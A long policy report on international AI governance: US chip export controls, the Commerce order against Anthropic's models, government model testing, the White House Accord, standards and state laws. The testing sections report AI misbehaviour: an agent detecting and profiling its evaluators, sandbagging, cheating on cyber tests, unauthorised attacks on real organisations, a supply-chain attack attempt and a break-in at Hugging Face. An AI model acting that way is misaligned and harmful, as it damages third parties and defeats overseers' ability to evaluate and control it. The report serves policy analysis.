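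Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in December 2025. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, more than six times the H20's, and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review, provided they have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their own chips, and it may send China no more than half as many units as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

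The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through America on their way to China. This lets the US government collect a 25% tariff on them.

Few orders for the H200 followed. Beijing pressed companies to buy Chinese chips where they could, and by the spring Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to almost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two Chinese designers were set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers. Supporters and opponents of the H200 sales in Washington had both expected China to want the chip. Supporters thought the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, and opponents thought they would give China the compute it lacked. Neither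 happened on much of a scale, because the Chinese government wanted to reduce dependence on Nvidia.

### The rental route

Chinese companies can also use American chips by renting them abroad. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that a licence requirement from November 2023 still covered chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian data centre.

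On 16 November 2026 Commerce filed a rule to stop this, and it took effect three days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The announcement had one odd detail. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.)

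The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, to get a licence if they know the centre will supply a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later starts supplying that much compute to such companies also needs a licence. Those already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. Recommendation systems of the sort online shops and social media use are exempt.

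"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, which would perform just under 10^25 FLOP in a year at the realistic speed used in the earlier training example. This is roughly the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese company could still train a respectable model abroad without a licence, but not one near today's frontier. The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones that share work, so a company might stay under the threshold by renting from several unlinked sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

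The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Chip factories must vet customers for advanced chips more carefully, since a Chinese designer can otherwise order the chips through a company in a third country. The rule formally repeals Biden's diffusion framework, including its control on model weights.

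### How much has China lost?

Chinese companies make far fewer AI chips than they want. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. This includes chips that use stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Memory is currently the main obstacle to China's AI chip production. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping chips with memory from a supplier it did not name. Processor manufacturing is less constrained. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and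 80,000 in 2027, enough for millions of Huawei processors a year. Smaller designers may still have to wait for capacity. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) doubted that Cambricon could meet its reported goal of tripling output in 2026, because so many companies were competing for SMIC's best production lines.

Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, twice as many as the year before, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). By its specifications, a 910C is about four-fifths as fast as an H100. That output would therefore equal about 480,000 H100s, or about a third of the capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre.

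Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales. The Financial Times found that Chinese buyers obtained at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips in the three months after the H20 ban of April 2025. American prosecutors catch some of the sellers. In December 2025, on the same day that Trump said China could have H200s, they announced that they had broken up a network accused of trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

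If about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China, that was equivalent to close to half of Huawei's 910C production the following year. This is a lot for China but very little compared with Nvidia's sales, which run to millions of chips a year. The controls leak, but smuggling could not supply an industry the size of America's.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from these numbers. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, they trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and they are still some months behind. If Chinese developers had only 4% of the compute available to Americans, they would need a 25-fold improvement in training methods to match a given American model. That would take about 17 months at the tenfold yearly rate discussed earlier, and almost three years at the threefold rate. At these rates, a seven-month lag corresponds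 to only about a two- to fourfold gap in training compute.

Part of the explanation must be that Chinese developers have far more compute than Huawei makes, since they own older Nvidia chips, bought H20s while they could, and rent compute abroad. They also learn from published American research and from the outputs of American models. And a company can put its scarce chips into one large training run, leaving fewer for experiments and for serving customers. So the controls have probably limited how many people can use China's models more than how good the best ones are. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Nobody knows how large the lag would be without the controls.

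### Self-sufficiency and rare earths

Critics argue that this modest delay is not worth it because the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. In *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-owned Global Times, Zhang (2026) credited tighter American controls with speeding up the drive for self-sufficiency and cited the memory maker CXMT, whose third-quarter revenue was seven times that of a year earlier.

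CXMT is a poor example. Its chief executive attributed the increase to new capacity and to higher prices during a worldwide shortage of ordinary memory. That shortage would have enriched CXMT with or without export controls. Beijing had also been spending heavily on chips since 2014, eight years before the first broad controls. The controls did change customers' behaviour. Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to put up with Huawei's chips and software while they could buy Nvidia's, and now their spending helps Huawei improve. This is a real drawback of the controls, but it would be hard to undo. China's cool response to the H200 suggests that Beijing will protect its chipmakers even when Washington is willing to allow sales.

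The controls also invite retaliation. In December 2024, the day after the United States announced its restrictions on HBM and chipmaking tools, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. Rare earths give China more leverage. These metals are used in the magnets in cars, missiles and wind turbines, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, mainly in response to Trump's tariffs, and within weeks some Western carmakers had to halt production.

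A dispute that autumn was more directly about export controls. On 29 September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later China announced rare-earth rules modelled on US export controls, under which foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export some goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the ownership rule until 9 November 2026, and China suspended its October rules for a year.

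Export controls give America leverage, as their supporters often say, since China repeatedly asks for relief from them. But China has leverage too. In July 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the resumption of H20 sales to China to a deal on rare-earth magnets. In July 2026 S&P Global cited a CSIS finding that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, its longest pause since 2008. The US government seems to be avoiding another fight over magnets, although the November rule shows that its caution has limits. America's advantage in chips and China's in rare earths will both shrink as each country builds its own supply, and it is hard to say whose will shrink first.

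### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 Commerce used the same legal powers against an American developer, Anthropic. On 12 June the company received a letter that barred foreign nationals, including its own employees and others inside the United States, from using its recently released models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice.

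The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of Anthropic had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that the company had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks.

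"Is informed" letters about chip sales to China are fairly routine, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found the letter legally new in two ways. Commerce treated a model itself as controlled technology and treated using the model over the internet as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The letter also relied on a power meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to Canadians and Britons too, and one customer with employees in Canada sued.

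*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) set out three things such an order might control. Model weights fit export law best, but they stay on the company's servers when customers use a model, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees. Particular outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. General use of the model fits least well. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS authority over remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the letter named the two models but no particular outputs, which makes it harder to defend as a control on outputs. The November chip rule avoids having to call chip rental an export by requiring a licence to send a chip to a data centre that will rent it out, or to switch a chip to that use.

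On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

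The episode shows that export law can quickly change how an American developer behaves. Commerce relied on a general export statute from 2018 because no law written for AI models gave it such a power. Other companies noticed, presumably as intended. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary system for testing models before release.

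It is a crude way to govern, though. BIS sent the letter without the review by other departments that a licence application gets, and it had published no standard that a model must meet. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should write such a process into law. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch", and a technology industry source told Axios that buyers abroad would now hesitate to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). An administration that wants the world to run on American models can't use this power often. Nor can it use the power on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

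### Access to hardware, but not conduct

A licence can control who gets chips, how many they get and, to some extent, who uses them afterwards. The January and November rules limit performance and volume, and require laboratory tests and checks on remote users. They do not require the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities, secure their weights or report accidents, so a Chinese developer that does all of these things faces the same limits as one that does none. BIS could write such conditions into its licences, and some people want the two presidents to trade chips for safety commitments. That offer would be worth less now that Chinese companies are turning down the H200.

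The rules restrain American developers at home even less. Training a model in Texas for American customers is not an export, however large or dangerous the model is. Commerce was able to pressure Anthropic because the company, like every leading American developer, has foreign customers and staff. But Commerce chose when to apply that pressure and could drop it at will, so China gets no assurance from it. Chip controls may even make American developers less cautious if they try to extend their lead rather than use the time for safety. McBride and Thierer, who prefer American leadership to a treaty, would see nothing wrong with that.

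Export controls also conflict with plans to verify a future treaty, which rely on counting chips as they leave TSMC. Every order that moves from Nvidia to Huawei shifts production to Chinese factories, where foreigners cannot count the chips without Beijing's permission. The longer the controls last, the more of China's compute will come from these factories.

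## What can model testing and industry standards do without a treaty?

The leading American developers already let government testers examine new models before release, though no chip licence obliges a developer to test its models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute do most of this testing. Neither can stop a release, but both can find a dangerous ability early enough for a company or a government to act on it, as the American government began to do in June 2026.

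### Inside a government test

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who got round its refusal to help with a cyberattack, for example.

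Britain's AI Security Institute publishes much more about its work. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In its easier cyber tests, a model has to break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. In the harder ones, an agent has to take over a whole simulated network, which requires many steps. In spring 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks.

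For biology and chemistry, testers mainly check whether a model gives real help to an untrained person trying to make a weapon. In October the institute also looked at whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools achieves less.

Because nobody can safely stage a real loss of control, testers measure the abilities a model would need for this, such as copying itself to other computers or breaking out of the isolated "sandbox" it runs in. They also look for signs that the model would misuse these abilities, for example by sabotaging safety research when it gets the chance.

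Testers then attack the safeguards that the developer plans to ship. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that such safeguards are improving, but the institute found a way to bypass them in every system it tested.

### From a result to a decision

The developer can respond to a bad test result by retraining the model, filtering dangerous requests or selling only to vetted customers. It can also release the model unchanged. In Britain the developer makes the final decision, as it did in the United States until this year.

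The Trump administration had dismissed its predecessor's safety efforts as a burden on industry, but it changed course after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) called the change a "policy pirouette".

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying agency, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, but Trump put off signing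 it after industry objected, according to PPC Land.

Only cyber abilities count towards this threshold. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI might still test it under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find the risks.

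The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. But on 26 June, two weeks after Commerce's letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". By 8 July the government had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials had therefore delayed the broad release of a frontier model for up to twelve days, although no law required their approval.

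Fortune (2026) reported that on 4 August the administration and the main companies agreed on a permanent framework, which the government does not plan to publish. The public therefore can't find out which models it covers or what the threshold is.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers the system voluntary "in name only" and fears that a president could use it to favour one company or political party. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains how such a scheme can become compulsory even without threats. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to take part to learn whether its model is covered, and early access for trusted partners gives participants a commercial advantage. Just Security argued in June that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme that had no basis in statute. That may be true of a formal scheme, but OpenAI complied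 with a request, and it is hard for a company to challenge a request in court after accepting it.

RANE, a risk consultancy, worries that the restrictions will let Chinese rivals win. A twelve-day delay matters little when those rivals are some months behind, though longer reviews could become a problem. The secrecy is a bigger drawback for international governance, because other governments cannot adopt a threshold they are not allowed to read.

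### The international network and China's counterpart

In November 2024 ten governments and the institutes they fund began working together on testing as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In late 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", which probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay.

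The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' joint tests are mostly about how to test. For one exercise, members translated 6,000 prompts to test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They also ran more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 tasks for agents, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They found that safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and that AI graders were less reliable in some languages. An institute that tests only in English could therefore pass a model that is unsafe in Swahili.

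Britain, Singapore and Japan led a later exercise to develop shared methods for testing agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and met in Seoul.

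A French minister has little reason to act on a British result unless French experts trust the method behind it. The network doesn't issue joint verdicts on new models, and no member has promised to act on another's findings. More countries are building the expertise to take part. Germany decided on 8 June to create its own institute, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026).

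Britain and the United States do more together than the network does. In July they published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at cyber tasks. The British institute separately estimated that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

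China is not a member of the network. Its nearest equivalent to a testing institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in February 2025 from existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Shanghai laboratory has tested models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, so Chinese researchers study many of the same dangers as British researchers. But the association has no laboratory of its own that other governments could treat as their counterpart. The United States and China could still exchange testing methods directly if their leaders wanted to.

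### What the tests miss

A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a model's failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Suppose a model fails the same hacking task in all 50 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of almost 6% would fail all 50 about one time in twenty. An attacker who tried 100 times with that model would almost certainly succeed at least once.

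Most evaluations cap the computing power that an agent may use on a task, which causes a similar error. The AI Security Institute found that raising the cap changed how capable the agents seemed and how fast frontier capabilities seemed to be advancing. A criminal group or foreign army with a larger budget than the testers might therefore get more out of the same model.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. The British institute put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide its location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research. A model that can do this could behave well only when it detects a test. Models can also hide their abilities, which researchers call "sandbagging". CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*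 (2026) reports that the institute found some models could do this when prompted. This is weaker evidence than a model sandbagging unprompted would be, but it shows that a low score can be deliberate.

Scores can also overstate a model's abilities. In July the institute reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model that finds an unintended shortcut to the answer may look better at hacking than it is, although skill at finding such shortcuts is itself worrying.

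Testing AI models has become dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation at the British institute, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others will install. The institute has since tightened its security but says work remains. A test at OpenAI also caused harm last summer. An inspectorate that tested every frontier model would therefore need very secure facilities.

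Most government testing also takes place shortly before release. By then, a company may have used the model internally for months, including for AI research, and a pre-release review does not cover that period. The British and American institutes can start testing Chinese open-weight models once the weights are public, but that is too late to stop the release.

### The White House Accord

After the summer's break-ins, the White House turned to the companies' internal controls. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six.

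The one-page accord describes four layers of control, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, so that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator independently does the same. A committee of independent board members receives the reports.

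The accord had no dates at first. The six companies have now agreed on some with the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
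| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Somewhat oddly, companies will hire auditors a month before they have to decide what the auditors should measure them against. The standards are internal, so six companies could adopt six different ones. Stan notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) makes the related criticism that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight.

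Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). That defence is reasonable, because an auditor who works for several developers will be able to compare them, and that work could produce common practices even if the White House never writes any. The administration was also considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. For now, a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and the displeasure of a government that has already shown it can take models off the market.

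### How standards cross borders

A technical standard is voluntary on its own. It spreads when someone who controls something valuable, such as access to a market or a contract, requires compliance in return.

The EU can set rules for AI models offered in its market. Its AI Act requires developers of the largest models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They then test for four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They send the results to the EU's AI Office and normally have to let independent evaluators test the model as well.

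OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

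A developer that runs the tests for Europe has little reason to repeat them for each country, so American and Asian users get some of the benefit. But the code lets each company set its own limits on risk, within reason, so it mainly spreads a common procedure rather than common limits on risk.

China also uses access to its market to enforce standards. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must first register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials judge applications partly by a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would struggle to register.

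The Chinese standard is more specific than the European code. It lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Most of the risks concern what a model says, such as discrimination or calls to overthrow the state, rather than what an agent might do to a computer network. The standard has little influence on American developers, most of whom don't offer their chatbots in China. But users abroad can still encounter some of the resulting refusals in Chinese open-weight models.

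The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is one of the few places where American and Chinese experts write AI standards together. Its best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, keep records and correct mistakes. Outside certifiers check compliance, and several large American developers hold certificates. A certificate shows that a company has a process for managing AI, but the company can still train a dangerous model.

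ISO standards also tend to take about three years, far too long for a threshold on frontier models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) therefore proposed developing standards on several tracks. The small group of countries that signed a declaration at the Seoul summit could move quickly on safety thresholds but would lack legitimacy elsewhere. A second group would add China, and the ISO committee would bring in countries such as Brazil, Egypt and India. This division makes sense, although the first group depends on an American government that now keeps its own threshold secret.

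Governments can also promote AI standards through their own spending. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs American national security agencies to ensure that any AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. If those agencies developed tests for these qualities, suppliers would have to pass them to win contracts, and allied armies that wanted compatible systems might use the same tests.

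Insurers could in principle encourage model testing by charging less to cover audited models. In the 1890s American fire insurers backed a laboratory, now called UL, to test electrical goods, and its mark became a practical requirement for selling them. But insurers can also refuse to cover AI risks, and some are doing so. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard American insurance policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers also have almost no history from which to price an AI catastrophe.

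Liability law puts more direct pressure on companies. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules cover software, including AI. If a claimant shows that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm they suffered, the court will presume that the product was defective. American courts can treat compliance with an accepted industry standard as evidence of reasonable care. Both rules give companies a reason to follow standards before anyone forces them to, but only for harms that leave victims who can sue and a company that can pay damages.

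### State laws and bills in Congress

Some American states have passed binding rules for AI developers, though Congress has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also summarize for the state the risks from their internal use of models, which partly covers the period that pre-release tests miss. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

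New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same revenue threshold and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and will also require annual independent audits from 2028, so companies that hire auditors under the White House Accord will soon need them anyway.

These laws have effects beyond the three states because developers publish one framework for everyone. A regulator in Seoul can read the commitments OpenAI has made under California's law and ask why Koreans should get weaker ones. The laws may not survive, however, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

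Federal bills range from mild to very strict. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in June when OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. By early December, Transformer counted three major proposals, none of which has become law. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

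### Are the rules converging? The case of incident reports

Nearly all AI regulators want developers to report serious accidents, so incident reporting is a fair test of whether their rules are converging.

| Rules | What must be reported | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency services office |
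| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | "Critical safety incidents", much as in California | 72 hours | State government |
| EU (code of practice) | Serious harm to people, rights, property or critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office |
| China (cybersecurity incident rules of November 2025) | Large network and data incidents, whether or not AI caused them | 4 hours for most operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Internet regulator or the sector's authority |
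| White House Accord | No specific duty | None | Nobody |

The European rules and the American state rules all put the duty on the developer and single out loss of control as a danger, which few lawmakers would have done in 2022. Their different deadlines are inconvenient but don't conflict, because a company can meet them all by working to the shortest.

The definitions of a reportable incident differ more. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so under California's law the duty to report would probably have depended on whether they deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, and on whether the evaluation was designed to provoke such behaviour. The European code would more likely have required a report, within five days, if the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. China's rules put the duty on whoever runs the affected network,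 so a company like Hugging Face in China would have had to report a large enough break-in within hours, while the agents' developer might have had no duty to report it.

Europe and the American states are therefore converging on what developers must do, partly because they regulate the same few companies. They agree less on which models to cover, since the EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at a tenth of California's compute threshold. China has the shortest deadlines, but its rules grew out of network security and control of online content, and have moved only slightly towards the Western ones. None of these rules requires a government that receives a report to warn another country.

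## What can coalitions of like-minded states do?

Governments that already agree can act without waiting for the rest of the world. Japan and the EU, for example, could promise to warn each other of serious AI accidents without asking the US or China. Coalitions have a harder time winning over countries that dislike their rules, and the coalitions that succeed usually work as clubs, which reserve some benefits for members.

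### How a club works

Members of a club share a benefit that outsiders lack, and accept rules in return. For AI, the benefit could be chips, frontier models, a large market or early warning of threats. Robert Trager's proposal for trade barriers against countries that fail to regulate their AI developers would create such a club. The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known case for clubs in a 2015 paper on climate policy. In his model, countries did little to cut emissions if there was no penalty for staying out, but a small tariff on outsiders' goods led most of them to join.

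A country will join a club if membership is worth more to it than the best alternative. Suppose, for illustration, that the club's chips and models are worth 10 to a country and the burden of following its rules is 4, so membership is worth 6. The country will join if its only alternative is older chips and free models worth 3, but not if another supplier offers chips and models worth 7 with no conditions.

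A rival's offer also improves as more countries take it up, because each customer helps pay for factories and software. Suppose the offer is worth 1, plus 0.5 for every country that uses it, and club membership is worth between 5 and 7. With eight users, the rival's offer is worth 5, and they would do better to join the club. With twelve, it is worth 7, so they stay, and the club's own members start to think about leaving. A club that makes its rules too demanding or shuts out too many countries can therefore create its own competitor. One already exists in AI chips, because China's home market is large enough to support it.

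The club must also let outsiders join if they follow its rules. A country that would be refused even if it followed them has no reason to comply and a strong reason to build its own supply.

### The Hiroshima process

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct, which asks developers of advanced AI to test for serious risks, secure their models and share information about incidents. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected and published companies' voluntary reports on how they follow the code. About twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took part in the first round.

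The reports that companies send to the OECD make the companies easier to compare. But the OECD doesn't check whether the reports are true, and a company loses nothing by not sending one. Because anyone can read the reports, a coalition can't offer access to them as a benefit for members only.

The G7's leaders don't seem very interested in the process. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to the reporting framework in May 2026. A month later, at their summit in Évian, France, the leaders adopted nine declarations without mentioning the process, though they had lunch with the heads of several AI companies and made fairly detailed commitments on children's use of AI.

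The code may still have had some influence. The EU and California now require large developers to do several of the things it recommends, such as reporting serious incidents. But companies were making similar promises at the AI summits, so it is hard to tell how much the G7 contributed. Its members could give companies more reason to file the reports by, for instance, buying AI only from those that do.

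### Pax Silica and the American export programme

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries seeking secure supplies of what AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven signatories at the launch and 25 by August 2026. The EU joined on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

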